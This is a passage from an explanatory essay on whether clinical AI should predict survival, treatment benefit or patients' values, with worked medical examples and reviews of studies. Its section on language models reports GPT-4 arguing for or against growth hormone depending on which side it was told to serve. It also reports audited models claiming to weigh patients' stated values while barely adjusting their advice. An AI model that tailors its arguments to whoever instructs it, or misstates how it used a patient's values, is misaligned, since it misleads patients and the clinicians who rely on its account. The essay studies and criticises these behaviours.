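*From algorithms to action* (van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical medical version of the example. People with advanced lung cancer tend to die sooner if their tumours grow fast, so an accurate model predicts short survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. A clinician might then spare these patients palliative radiotherapy, thinking they will not live long enough to benefit. But fast-growing tumours are more susceptible to radiation, so the clinician would be withholding it from the people it helps most. This mistake would be easy to make in practice.

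Now suppose the drug is so toxic for frail patients that only 20% survive with it, and the other figures stay the same. Treatment now lowers a frail patient's chance of survival by 10 points. Treating the robust group still leaves 105 survivors, while treating the frail group would leave 90. Choosing by survival and choosing by benefit now both select the robust group, because it has the better outlook and also gains more. With the other figures fixed, the two rules agree whenever frail patients' survival with treatment is below 35%, the point at which both groups would gain five points.

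The forecasts cannot show which version of the example is true. A model trained on untreated patients would predict 70% survival for the robust and 30% for the frail in both versions. A model trained on treated patients would give different figures for the frail but would still rank the robust first in both.

### Age as a stand-in for fitness

Developers rarely have a record of treatment benefit, so they train their models on proxy outcomes. The proxy furthest from benefit is chronological age, which FaceAge and FAHR-FaceAge are trained to predict. Age labels don't record illness, treatment or response to treatment, so any information about health in the models' predictions comes from their errors in estimating age.

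Some of those errors reflect health. Haugg and colleagues found that current smokers looked older for their age than former smokers, who looked older than people who had never smoked. Other errors, such as those caused by smiling or a change of lighting, do not reflect health. Miroslaw Bober, a professor of machine learning at the University of Surrey, noted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study testing an AI tool using a face photograph* that these changes altered the estimate by around two years on average, and by considerably more in some cases. Bober also pointed out that the model estimates age from appearance and does not measure any underlying ageing process.

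A doctor who decides against chemotherapy because a patient's face looks old is assuming that the face indicates poor reserve, and that people with poor reserve gain less from the drugs. The studies of face age measured survival and tested neither assumption. The group's two newer measures often disagree even as signs of ill health. The correlation between a patient's age gap and FAHR-FaceSurvival score was only 0.21 in Boston and 0.16 in Maastricht. Haugg and colleagues interpret this to mean that the two measures complement each other, which may be right for predicting death but doesn't help a doctor decide which of two conflicting scores bears on treatment.

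### Survival among patients who all had treatment

FAHR-FaceSurvival was trained on deaths instead of ages, but only among patients who had received radiotherapy. At best it estimates the first probability in the benefit formula, survival with treatment. It cannot estimate the second, survival without treatment, because its data include no patients who went without radiotherapy. A doctor had also already judged each patient in the data suitable for radiotherapy.

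*Multimodal Assessment of Biological Age Following Radiation Therapy*, a 2026 study of 670 people with early-stage lung cancer, has the same gap. All of them had stereotactic radiotherapy, which aims a few high doses precisely at the tumour. The paper suggests that patients with limited life expectancy may gain little from this treatment and could be considered for observation instead. That is plausible for someone with a small, slow-growing tumour and severe heart disease, but the study cannot test it because it had no untreated patients. Its best combination of face age and lung function predicted one-year survival with an AUC of only about 0.6, so a clinic that used it to select people for observation would include many who had years to live.

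The study also provides little evidence about which patients the treatment harms. Only 14 patients developed symptomatic lung inflammation, and face age did not predict it, but with so few cases the study could easily have missed a real link. It had no systematic data on fatigue or chest wall pain.

This way of building models is common. van Geloven and colleagues cite a systematic review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All 58 studies in the review used only patients who had been on the machine, yet the main stated aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it. Researchers have proposed similar uses for EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, and for models that predict survival after a transplant. These models were also built using only patients who had the procedure.

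### Survival that past care had improved

When the training data mix treated and untreated patients, a model's forecasts depend on which patients were treated. The standard example comes from a 1990s project in which Cooper and colleagues compared methods for predicting death from pneumonia. The plan was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. In the data, people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia, so a model trained on the data predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

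The pattern was real because, as van Geloven and colleagues explain, patients with asthma had often received intensive hospital care, and it had worked. The model correctly predicted that they would do well under the treatment policy of the time. Sending them home because of that prediction would have denied them the care their good outcomes depended on.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) reports that the project's most accurate model was a neural network, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The team still chose logistic regression for use with patients. They had found the asthma pattern in a third model, made of rules that people could read, and worried that the neural network had learned other patterns like it that nobody could see. A better AUC would not have protected a patient with asthma, because the asthma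 pattern made the predictions more accurate.

Preventive medicine has a less obvious version of the problem. British general practitioners use a model called QRISK3 to help decide who should take statins, which lower cholesterol. It estimates a patient's ten-year risk of heart disease, but its developers did not account for people who began taking statins during those years. Some patients may therefore have a low predicted risk because similar patients went on to take the drug their doctors are now considering.

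For frail patients whom hospitals have undertreated, a model predicts worse survival than they could have had with treatment, which is the opposite of the error for asthma patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows formally that withholding treatment because of such a prediction harms those whom the treatment would have helped.

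### Cost as a stand-in for need

Some models that guide care predict something other than a health outcome. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American hospitals used to find patients for a programme of extra help, such as additional nursing and appointments. The programme was for people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of each patient's care.

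Cost understates need when people get less care for the same illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for White patients. The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for both groups, so it gave Black patients lower scores than equally ill White patients. At the score that automatically identified someone for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

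They then worked with the developer to retrain the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and cost. This removed 84% of the bias, measured as the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients compared with White patients who had the same score. Predicting cost more accurately would not have corrected the bias. Even the improved label measures illness, though, and extra appointments may not help the sickest patients most.

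### Estimating benefit from trials

No patient can both have a treatment and go without it, so nobody can observe an individual's benefit. Researchers can only estimate an average for a group of similar people. Randomised trials make this fairly simple because they assign treatment by chance. Treated and untreated participants are therefore alike on average, and any large difference in survival is probably due to the treatment. But most trials report one average effect for all participants, and few are big enough to estimate the effect reliably for each combination of age, frailty and type of tumour.

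*The Predictive Approaches to Treatment effect Heterogeneity (PATH) statement* (2020) gives an expert panel's guidance on using trials to estimate a patient's outcome with and without treatment, taking all the relevant features into account together. Researchers usually compare patients one feature at a time, such as men with women and then old with young. This produces many false findings and ignores that every patient belongs to several groups.

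The panel distinguished two methods. In risk modelling, researchers use a prognostic model to sort participants into groups, such as quarters, by their risk of a bad outcome. They then compare treated with untreated people within each group. In effect modelling, they estimate the benefit directly, with a statistical or machine-learning model that lets the treatment effect vary with the patient's features.

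Risk modelling relies on a piece of arithmetic that statisticians call risk magnification. If a treatment prevents the same fraction of bad outcomes in everyone, then:

benefit = fraction prevented × risk without treatment

A drug that prevents a quarter of deaths saves two in every 100 people whose untreated risk is 8%, and ten in every 100 whose risk is 40%. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025), a review of work that followed the PATH guidance, includes a real example from two trials in which surgery for localized prostate cancer reduced the rate of death from the disease by about 45% at every level of risk. For the lowest-risk quarter of today's patients, that reduction would lower the chance of dying of prostate cancer within 15 years by only about 0.2 percentage points.

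An average effect can hide benefit to some patients and harm to others. Combined trials of full-dose heparin, a blood thinner, found no overall effect among people in hospital with COVID-19. But when researchers sorted the patients by risk, those in the lower 60% of the range clearly benefited and those in the top 30% appeared to do worse. This is a real case of the toxic version of the two-group example. Researchers could detect it because the trials included both treated and untreated people at every level of risk.

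Effect modelling is more flexible than risk modelling, but much easier to get wrong. Selby and colleagues examined 65 reports that drew on 162 trials. Among analyses that claimed to find differences in benefit between patients, they judged 20 of 23 risk-modelling analyses credible (87%), compared with 10 of 31 effect-modelling analyses (32%). A typical effect model tested 17 patient features, often with little prior reason to think that they mattered. Two teams applied the same machine-learning method to the same pair of blood pressure trials, and only one found that benefit varied. The best safeguard is probably to test a model on a separate group of patients. Nine of the ten credible effect models had performed well in such a test.

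Researchers can also use trial data to compare decision rules before anyone adopts them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe selecting the participants whose random assignment happened to match a rule's recommendation, then averaging their outcomes. In a trial of the drug in the two-group example, the rule "treat the robust" would match the treated robust patients, 75% of whom survived, and the untreated frail patients, 30% of whom survived. With groups of equal size, the average is 52.5%. "Treat the frail" would match groups with 70% and 50% survival, an average of 60%. For 200 patients, these averages equal the 105 and 120 survivors calculated earlier.

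### Estimating benefit from patient records

Hospital records cover far more people than trials do, including people trials turn away, but doctors chose who got treatment. Suppose a hospital gave the drug to 80 of its 100 robust patients and 20 of its 100 frail ones. Of the 100 treated patients, 60 robust and 10 frail survive, or 70%. Of the 100 untreated patients, 14 robust and 24 frail survive, or 38%. The drug appears to add 32 percentage points to survival, but its true average benefit across the two groups is 12.5. The other 19.5 points arise because doctors mostly treated robust patients, who were more likely to survive anyway.

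Frailty here is a confounder, meaning that it affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome. If the records include frailty, comparing treated and untreated patients who are equally frail recovers the true figures of 5 points for the robust and 20 for the frail. Another method, inverse probability weighting, counts each treated frail patient five times, because only one frail patient in five got the drug, and adjusts the other patients' weights in the same way. If the records leave out frailty, neither method can correct for it, even with more patients or a more powerful model.

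Confounding can also make a useful treatment look harmful. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a heart disease model based on more than 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure tablets, the model estimates a five-year risk of 11%. Changing the entry to "no tablets" lowers the estimate to 8%, but she would be unwise to stop taking them. Doctors prescribe the tablets to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises the risk of heart disease, and the model did not include that history.

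Adjusting for every available variable can also mislead. In a model of COVID-19 deaths among more than 17 million British adults, current smoking appeared to be protective. One likely reason is that the model also adjusted for lung diseases, which smoking causes, and so hid part of the harm. The researchers had warned against reading their results as cause and effect, but according to van Geloven and colleagues, the finding almost led France to leave smokers out of its shielding policies. Researchers therefore have to decide which variables are causes and which are consequences before they adjust. They usually draw a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, which lets readers challenge individual assumptions.

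Statisticians call this approach prediction under intervention because the model predicts what would happen if a doctor took a particular action. *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions* (2020) identified two main ways to do it. Researchers can estimate a patient's untreated risk from records and then apply a treatment effect measured in trials, or they can estimate both the risk and the effect from records. The review described methods for checking such models as still at an early stage.

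Later work has moved towards harder decisions. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) deals with choices that recur over years and involve several treatments at once, such as statins, blood pressure tablets, diet and exercise. *Counterfactual prediction from machine learning models* combines a trial with a database of similar patients, because people who enrol in trials may not represent the patients a hospital sees. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* argues for these methods in intensive care, where clinicians' responses to a forecast can distort the data used to train later models. All of this work still depends on records of the reasons for treatment. A doctor's sense that a patient "looked too weak" may be the most important confounder, and it often goes unrecorded.

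### The reply from advocates of prognosis

Advocates of prognosis can accept the arithmetic but still doubt that doctors can act on it. Frail patients are rarely in trials, so there is least evidence about the people whose treatment is most in question. Van Geloven and colleagues concede that strict entry criteria and small size often make trials poorly suited to individual prediction. A doctor who wants to know what full-dose chemotherapy would add for a frail 82-year-old will often have to extrapolate from fitter people.

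That can be badly wrong, as the two-group example shows. Among robust patients, the drug reduces deaths from 30 to 25 in 100, or by a sixth. Applying the same reduction to frail patients, whose untreated risk of death is 70%, gives an estimated benefit of about 12 percentage points. The true benefit is 20 points in the first version and minus 10 in the second. This estimate would favour treating frail patients in both versions, even though in the second the drug kills more of them than it saves.

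A forecast of survival is also easier to check. It requires only waiting six months and counting the deaths, while checking a claim about benefit requires a comparison group or strong assumptions. Ignoring past treatment sometimes does little harm to a model's predictions. In *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario*, researchers estimated the risk that prostate cancer would spread if no patient had surgery. Updating an existing model for that scenario improved its performance only slightly. They expect a larger difference where treatment has a stronger effect on the outcome, which is also where the decision to treat matters most.

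The advocates argue that high baseline risk often predicts absolute benefit, and the review by Selby and colleagues supports them. In 12 of the 20 credible risk-modelling analyses, the treatment had a similar relative effect at all levels of risk, so people at higher risk gained more in absolute terms. In another four, both the relative and absolute effects were larger at higher risk. A good prognostic model could have helped doctors choose patients in all 16.

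But in those 16 analyses, the patients with the worst outlook were the ones to treat first. Doctors who withhold treatment because of a poor forecast assume the opposite, that benefit falls as risk rises. Only the remaining four analyses fit that assumption, and in two of them patients in the middle of the risk range gained most. Selby and colleagues suggest that patients at extremely high risk may have irreversible disease, or other conditions that would cause the same outcome regardless of treatment. The count is only a rough guide to frail patients, because the reviewers included only reports that cited the PATH statement, and the participants had all been well enough to join a trial.

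A short life expectancy is a good reason to expect less from treatment when patients are likely to die of something other than the illness being treated. Take a slow-growing tumour that would kill one in five people within five years if nothing else killed them first. Suppose that of 100 robust patients, five die of other causes and the tumour kills 19 of the remaining 95. Of 100 frail patients, suppose that 60 die of other causes and the tumour kills eight of the remaining 40. A perfect cure could save at most 19 robust patients and eight frail ones. A short life expectancy is a much weaker reason to expect less from treatment when its main cause is the illness that doctors propose to treat, such as a severe pneumonia. A single figure for the risk of death does not distinguish the two situations, so a model intended to guide treatment would at least have to separate deaths that the treatment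 might prevent from deaths that it could not.

The researchers who favor causal prediction accept ordinary forecasts in some cases. Van Amsterdam and colleagues accept that an ordinary prognostic model may be enough if it can be tested cheaply by giving it to some groups of clinicians at random and comparing their patients' outcomes. Van Geloven and colleagues would also allow forecasts for psychological support and for planning care. That would include the Pennsylvania prompts to talk with patients about their wishes, but not a flag that a patient is unlikely to tolerate aggressive therapy, because the flag bears directly on whether the patient is offered the therapy.

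## The case for following patients' goals and clinicians' judgement

Even a correct estimate of a treatment's benefit does not determine whether a patient should have it. Two people with the same prognosis and expected gain can reasonably choose differently, so on this view no outcome measure can be the right target by itself. Birch, Creel and colleagues (2022) state this position in the title of their paper, *Clinical decisions using AI must consider patient values*.

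Suppose two women, Anna and Ruth, are both 79 and have the same cancer. Without treatment, each can expect eight months at home, looking after herself. With treatment, each can expect 14 months, two in hospital and 12 at home with help to wash and dress. Anna wants as much time as possible with a new grandchild. Ruth has lived alone for 30 years and dreads depending on anyone. Each woman rates a month in hospital and a month at home with help against a month of independent life at home, which counts as 1.

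| | Anna | Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| A month at home with help | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| A month in hospital | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total with treatment (14 months) | 11.8 | 6 |
| Total without treatment (8 months) | 8 | 8 |

Anna should accept the treatment and Ruth should refuse it, although it adds six months for both and a perfect model would give them identical figures. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) explain in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* that decision analysis separates the probability of an outcome from the value a person places on it, which is called its utility. One way to measure utility is the time trade-off, which asks how much time in good health someone would exchange for a longer period in worse health. Ruth would swap 12 months with help for six without, so a month with help has a utility of 0.5 for her. That value can't be read from the forecast, but she still needs the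 forecast because she would accept the treatment if it gave her more than 16 months at home.

### What seriously ill people accept and refuse

*Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients* (2002) reports a survey of 226 people aged 60 or over whose life expectancy was limited by cancer, heart failure or chronic lung disease. The researchers described a treatment and its outcome, and told participants that they would die of their disease without the treatment. Nearly everyone (98.7%) would accept a low-burden treatment that restored their current health. Of those, 11.2% would refuse it if it meant a heavy burden of hospital days, tests and invasive procedures. Far more would refuse if they would survive with severe functional impairment (74.4%) or cognitive impairment (88.8%). If a model is trained only on survival, all of these outcomes count as successes.

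Fewer people chose treatment as the likelihood of a bad result rose, and fewer chose it when that result was impairment than when it was death.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania asked 180 seriously ill inpatients to compare individual health states with death. In *What Do Hospitalized Patients Say Would Be Worse Than Death?*, written for the university's behavioural economics centre (CHIBE), one of the researchers reports that many patients rated being incontinent, bedridden, permanently confused or dependent on a breathing machine as no better than death. The researcher warns against taking these ratings literally, because people who think about one impairment tend to overlook the rest of life, and people often adapt to conditions they had expected to find intolerable.

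Having been through intensive care does not settle the question either. In *Intensive care decision-making, survival and dying well*, former intensive care patients described a conflict between wanting to survive and wanting a good death. One said of going through the same five or six days again, "You couldn't give me any money in the world".

Doctors cannot safely substitute their own preferences for a patient's. The systematic review *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* includes a survey that asked doctors and patients how much extra survival would make six months of chemotherapy worthwhile.

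| Extra survival | Physicians who would find it worthwhile | Patients who would find it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 18% | 42% |
| 2 months | 37% | 57% |
| 6 months | 86% | 79% |
| 24 months | 97% | 96% |

The patients were much more willing than the physicians to accept treatment for small gains. *Therapy Preferences in Melanoma Treatment* found the same pattern: 44% of patients but only 17% of health care providers preferred 16 weeks with moderate side effects to eight weeks with mild ones. But another survey in the review found the opposite. In that survey, 80% of physicians but only half of the patients chose 24 months on an immunotherapy with frequent severe side effects over three pain-free months without tumour treatment. A doctor who knows that colleagues tend to overtreat or undertreat still has to ask the patient. The doctors in SUPPORT often did not know their patients'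 wishes about resuscitation.

### Asking a model to take sides

Large language models seem well suited to this view because patients can tell them in ordinary words what matters. But other people can instruct the models too, as Yu and colleagues showed in 2024 with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Their example was a 14-year-old boy at the 10th percentile for height, with no known cause of short stature. His growth hormone peaked at 8 in a stimulation test, which is low by the United States cutoff of 10 but normal in many countries that use a cutoff of 7.

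The researchers told GPT-4 to act as the boy's endocrinologist and ask his insurer to approve growth hormone, and it strongly recommended starting treatment as soon as possible. When they told it to reply as the insurer, it refused because it saw no clear medical necessity. Both letters relied on the same finding, that the boy's bones had the maturity of a 15-year-old's. In the doctor's letter this meant that time for treatment was running out, and in the insurer's it meant he was growing as expected.

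Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) presents the case as a change in the AI's "moral and clinical judgment". This slightly overstates the change, because the instruction to the endocrinologist already asked for a letter seeking approval. But the case does show that readers can't tell whose interests an argument serves from its fluency or medical literacy. A forecast of nine months' survival could support either a request for chemotherapy or a refusal, and insurers already use algorithms in coverage decisions.

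### Two audits of language models' values

The growth hormone case did not show what a model favours when nobody tells it whose side to take. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 50 clinical dilemmas to 12 language models and 25 American physicians. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected more than half of those they reviewed and edited many of the rest. Each case offers two medically reasonable options, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or discharging them.

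The researchers labelled each option as promoting, violating or leaving untouched four values from medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (fairness between people). They then found the weights, *w*, that best explained each decision-maker's choices:

log-odds of choosing option 1 = *w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + *w*₃*d*₃ + *w*₄*d*₄

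Here, *d* is how much more option 1 favours a value than option 2 does, on a scale from −2 to +2. Someone who repeatedly picks the option that respects the patient's wishes, at the expense of other values, gets a large weight on autonomy. The last step converts the four weights into shares that add up to 100%.

The physicians often disagreed, and in 24 of the 50 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The models rarely changed their answers when a question was repeated. The researchers asked every question ten times, and the typical model gave the same answer at least nine times in 82% of cases, regardless of how divided the physicians were. Eight of the models had priorities within the range found among individual physicians. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of only 6% to 13%, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group.

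These shares depend heavily on the labels. When eight physicians relabelled the cases without seeing the original labels, the models' order by distance from the physician panel stayed roughly the same, but the top-ranked value changed for six of the 12 models. The evidence that some models differ from the panel is therefore stronger than the evidence about which value ranks highest for each model. The 25 physicians were volunteers, mostly from academic centres, and neither they nor the models could ask the patient further questions.

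The consistency is the more worrying result, because a patient who finds one doctor too eager to treat can ask for a second opinion, but a hospital that installs a single model gives every patient advice with the same leaning. Chandak and colleagues also rewrote the sentences about values in each case and retested three models. Rewording these sentences changed the recommendation less than 9% of the time, and reversing their ethical meaning changed it only 23% of the time.

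*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested more directly whether models respond to what patients want. The study gave four models one cancer case and one heart case, either with no statement from the patient or with one of 12, such as "Quality of life matters more than length of life". Each time, the model made a recommendation and scored its aggressiveness from 1 to 5.

With no stated preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. Every response from every model included a claim to have taken the patient's values into account, but patients' stated preferences moved the scores by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points, or 13% to 27% of the four-point range. (Basu also gives this as 3% to 7%, which divides by the range twice.) Eight of the stated preferences had an obvious direction, and DeepSeek-R1's scores moved the right way for all eight, while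 Gemini 3 Pro's did for five.

A small shift is not always a fault, because a model that starts at 2 can fall by only one point, and a patient's wish for gentler care should change little if the first recommendation was already gentle. The size of the gap is very uncertain because it is based on two cases and on scores that the models gave themselves. The finding that a model can acknowledge a patient's values without adjusting its advice to match seems more reliable. In a follow-up with GPT-5.2, an instruction to list the patient's values before answering made its advice slightly less responsive to them. Asking it to score each treatment against several criteria made the advice slightly more responsive, but the difference was not statistically significant.

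### Labels for a model's values

Isaac Kohane, a biomedical informatics researcher at Harvard, has argued for measuring such leanings systematically. Kohane's early work, *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), used triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. According to Harvard Magazine, Kohane judged 200 pairs of simulated patients and compared the decisions with those of three models. The models agreed well with Kohane in simple cases, but less well when both patients had acute needs. Showing the models examples of Kohane's decisions brought GPT-4 closer to them but moved Claude further away. One doctor's choices are a weak standard, and the models are now old, but the result suggests that showing a model examples of the desired behaviour does not always produce it.

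*The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposes an international effort to gather far more of these decisions. Its main component, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record what professionals, patients and other lay people decide, and what they think should happen. *Harvard Magazine* reports plans to compare places such as rural India and Chinese and American cities, and to test whether developers can adjust models to local values.

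Kohane and others have also proposed a "Values In the Model" label for clinical AI, which they compare to the nutrition label on food. The University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?* describes the label as a way to reveal a tool's priorities. Independent testers would run a tool on a library of difficult cases and report whether it leans towards aggressive or conservative treatment, and whether its choices look more like those of patients, clinicians or insurers. The label would separate values about one patient's care from values about money and resources.

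This would help a hospital choose between products, but it would be less useful to Ruth, who needs advice that follows her own priorities, whatever the model does on average. A single score could also mislead. In Basu's test, GPT-5.2 scored 4 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case, so a label would need separate results for each field of medicine. It would also need new results whenever the developer changed the model.

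### A model of what intensivists would do

Another version of the view is that the AI should aim to match clinicians' judgement. Experienced doctors notice things that records omit, and they often cannot explain how they reach a hard decision. A model could learn from their decisions without anyone having to write down the rule.

*Behaviour artificial intelligence technology to support the decision-making process* (Thoral, de Metz and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at two Amsterdam hospitals. The researchers invited 75 intensivists and fellows (doctors training in intensive care), and 36 completed the experiment. Each doctor read 25 hypothetical cases of patients already in intensive care and chose whether to continue life support, continue it for a one-week trial, or withdraw it. The cases varied in 12 respects, including age, frailty, expected organ damage and the views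 of the patient or family.

The researchers fitted a weight to each factor. Each 15-year step in age had a weight of −1.85, which divides the odds of continuing rather than withdrawing treatment by about six. Each step in frailty, for example from a score of 3–4 to 5–6, had a weight of −1.08, which divides the odds by about three. If the patient or family would probably find future physical disability unacceptable, rather than possibly acceptable, the weight was −3.28, which divides the odds by about 27.

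The example patient is a 70-year-old who is not improving but not suffering greatly. The patient has a frailty score of 3–4, had a life expectancy of one to five years before admission, and faces a few more weeks in intensive care. The doctors expect mild heart impairment, moderate lung impairment and some neurological disability afterwards, and the family thinks disability might be acceptable. The first row below shows the predictions from the published weights for this patient, and each later row changes one fact.

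| Patient | Continue | One-week trial | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 50% | 37% | 13% |
| Frailty score of 5–6 | 30% | 47% | 23% |
| Aged 85 | 23% | 40% | 37% |
| Disability probably unacceptable | 9% | 26% | 64% |

The system shows doctors these figures as the share of colleagues who would make each choice, and uses colours to mark which facts favour continuing treatment and which favour withdrawing it.

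The patient's values have the largest single weight in this model, which fits the ideal of following patients' goals. But the 30-year difference between ages 55 and 85 has a combined weight of −3.70, so it counts for more than the patient's own attitude to disability.

### Copying clinicians' views of age and frailty

The Amsterdam system can show how doctors weigh age, but not whether they weigh it correctly. The patients were hypothetical, so there were no outcomes to check the doctors' judgements against, and the cases did not name a disease. If intensivists underestimate how well older people recover, the system will repeat that error and present it to them as their colleagues' opinion.

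The weights also depend on which doctors take part. One step of frailty counted for slightly more than 15 years of age among the fellows, but less than half as much among the intensivists. The two groups differed significantly only on frailty, which is the criterion that matters most for the patients whose treatment is in dispute.

Thoral and colleagues acknowledge that the system may reinforce majority opinion. They display percentages instead of advice partly for that reason, but a doctor inclined to continue may still hesitate after reading that only 9% of colleagues would continue. They report that in similar experiments the general public chose withdrawal more often than doctors and nurses did, and recommend testing the model with the public and with patient groups. Four of the paper's authors own, co-founded or work for the company that developed the technology.

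Defenders can reply that doctors already apply these weights, inconsistently and without stating them. A department that sees "−1.85 per 15 years" in print can ask whether it wants to defend that number. This is a good argument for using the model to examine practice, but a weaker one for consulting it about an individual patient, because agreement among doctors is evidence of what they believe about frailty, and whether that belief is correct is still in question.

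### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

Patients on ventilators usually cannot discuss what they would accept, so information about their values will often come from relatives, who bring their own hopes and needs to the decision. A system that faithfully follows the family may therefore misjudge what the patient wants. American research on seriously ill patients found that they valued their present health more highly than their relatives believed, and that survivors' ratings rose over the following months.

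One remedy is to ask patients to record their wishes earlier, before they lose the capacity to state them. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025) explores AI agents for this kind of advance care planning. The agent's instructions include a person's goals, such as avoiding pain, and their reasons, such as wanting time with grandchildren. Reasons may be more useful than a list of refusals. For example, a man who refuses a ventilator because of his lung cancer might still want one for a few days to get through a treatable episode of heart failure.

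Basu cites a proposal by Earp and colleagues for a personalized patient preference predictor, which would estimate what a patient who can no longer decide would have chosen. It might be more accurate than a relative's guess, but it would have the same problem as survival estimates, because it could correctly predict how often people like Ruth refuse treatment and still be wrong about her. Many patients would prefer a looser arrangement, since most want their relatives to have some freedom to depart from earlier instructions.

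### Preferences that change with the question

Patients who can speak may give different answers depending on how a question is put. In an American trial, researchers gave seriously ill patients advance directive forms, some with a goal of care already selected. The share of patients choosing comfort was 77% when the form was preset to comfort, 61% with no preset, and 43% when it was preset to extending life. Yu and colleagues note that measured utilities are also sensitive to framing, so if someone had asked Ruth another way, her 0.5 might have been 0.7, which is high enough for her to accept the treatment.

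More thought does not necessarily help patients decide about life support. *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* describes a randomised trial that required some seriously ill inpatients to answer by instinct and encouraged others to deliberate. The two groups' choices about life support did not differ across four scenarios. The patients may already have had settled views that deliberation confirmed, or the deliberation may have been too brief to matter.

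People who favour an outcome measure can fairly object to basing a life-and-death decision on a preference this easy to move. But leaving the patient out does not remove the influence of presentation, because a treatment threshold is itself a kind of preset answer, and the patient may never see it. A doctor can at least describe a prognosis both ways, as eight in ten surviving and two in ten dying, and ask again on another day. The one-week trial in the Amsterdam experiment also gives patients and families time to learn how they feel about a treatment they had only imagined.

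Some preferences are probably firmer than others. The refusal rates of 74% and 89% for survival with severe impairment are far from an even split, even if different wording would have changed them somewhat. But patients' goals cannot settle a conflict between patients. If Anna and a neighbour both want the last intensive care bed, the hospital still has to decide who gets it, even if it knows exactly what each of them values.

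## The case for sharing scarce treatment by expected outcome

Advocates of ranking patients by expected outcome start from the fact that when two patients want the last intensive care bed, one will go without it whatever the hospital does. A hospital with no written rule still chooses, usually by giving the bed to whoever arrived first or has the most insistent doctor. Advocates would rather hospitals used a published rule that saves as many people as possible and that patients could read and challenge.

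Many lives can be at stake. In the earlier example of robust and frail patients, a hospital that allocated its 100 courses of the drug by lottery, to spare staff from ranking patients, would accept seven or eight more deaths than one that gave them to the patients expected to benefit most.

Queueing also favours some patients over others, because people who live near a hospital, recognise their symptoms early and can take time off work tend to reach the front first. *Survival benefit from liver transplantation for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma* calls waiting time "inherently flawed" as a basis for sharing livers, though it acknowledges that some people are uncomfortable with using predicted survival after a transplant instead.

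Even some critics of predictive algorithms accept part of the argument. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues oppose many uses of prediction to make decisions about people. But they see allocating organs as different, because thousands of patients have a reasonable claim to one and someone has to choose between them quickly.

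### Four aims and three patients

Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009), in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, sort the possible rules for allocating scarce treatment into four families. A rule can treat people equally, for example by drawing lots. It can also favour the worst-off, such as the sickest, maximise total benefit, counted in lives or years of life, or reward social usefulness, for example by treating nurses first in an epidemic. Persad and colleagues argue that no single principle covers everything that matters morally, so a workable system has to combine several.

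Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and three patients.

| | Leila, 30 | Martin, 62 | Joan, 84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival without the bed | 70% | 30% | 5% |
| Chance of survival with the bed | 90% | 80% | 25% |
| Gain in chance of survival | 20 points | 50 points | 20 points |
| Years of life left if she or he survives | 50 | 15 | 5 |
| Expected years of life gained | 10 | 7.5 | 1 |

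To save the most lives, the hospital would choose Martin, whose chance of survival rises most. To save the most years of life, it would choose Leila, whose expected gain is 10 years (a fifth of 50). To help the person in greatest need, meaning the one most likely to die without the bed, it would choose Joan. To give everyone an equal chance, it would draw lots.

If the same choice came up 100 times, always choosing Martin would save 50 lives, drawing lots would save about 30, and always choosing Leila or Joan would save 20. But always choosing Leila would gain 1,000 years of life, compared with 750 for Martin and 100 for Joan. Better forecasts would not settle which rule to use, since the hospital in this example already knows every number.

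The result also depends on how far ahead the hospital looks. If it counted only the first five years, Leila's expected gain would fall from 10 years to 1, Martin's would fall from 7.5 to 2.5, and Joan's would stay at 1. Martin would then come first whether the hospital counted lives or years. A statistician might set such a limit because longer records weren't available, without noticing that it changes who gets the bed.

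Persad and colleagues favour the complete lives system, which combines saving the most lives and the most years of life with priority for people aged roughly 15 to 40. Leila would get high priority under it. Critics object that it discriminates unfairly against children and gives too little practical guidance in central cases. In *Standing By Our Principles*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2010) reply that the two sides differ less than it seems, although the critics would also favour the sickest patients and consider quality of life.

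### Ranking liver patients by need

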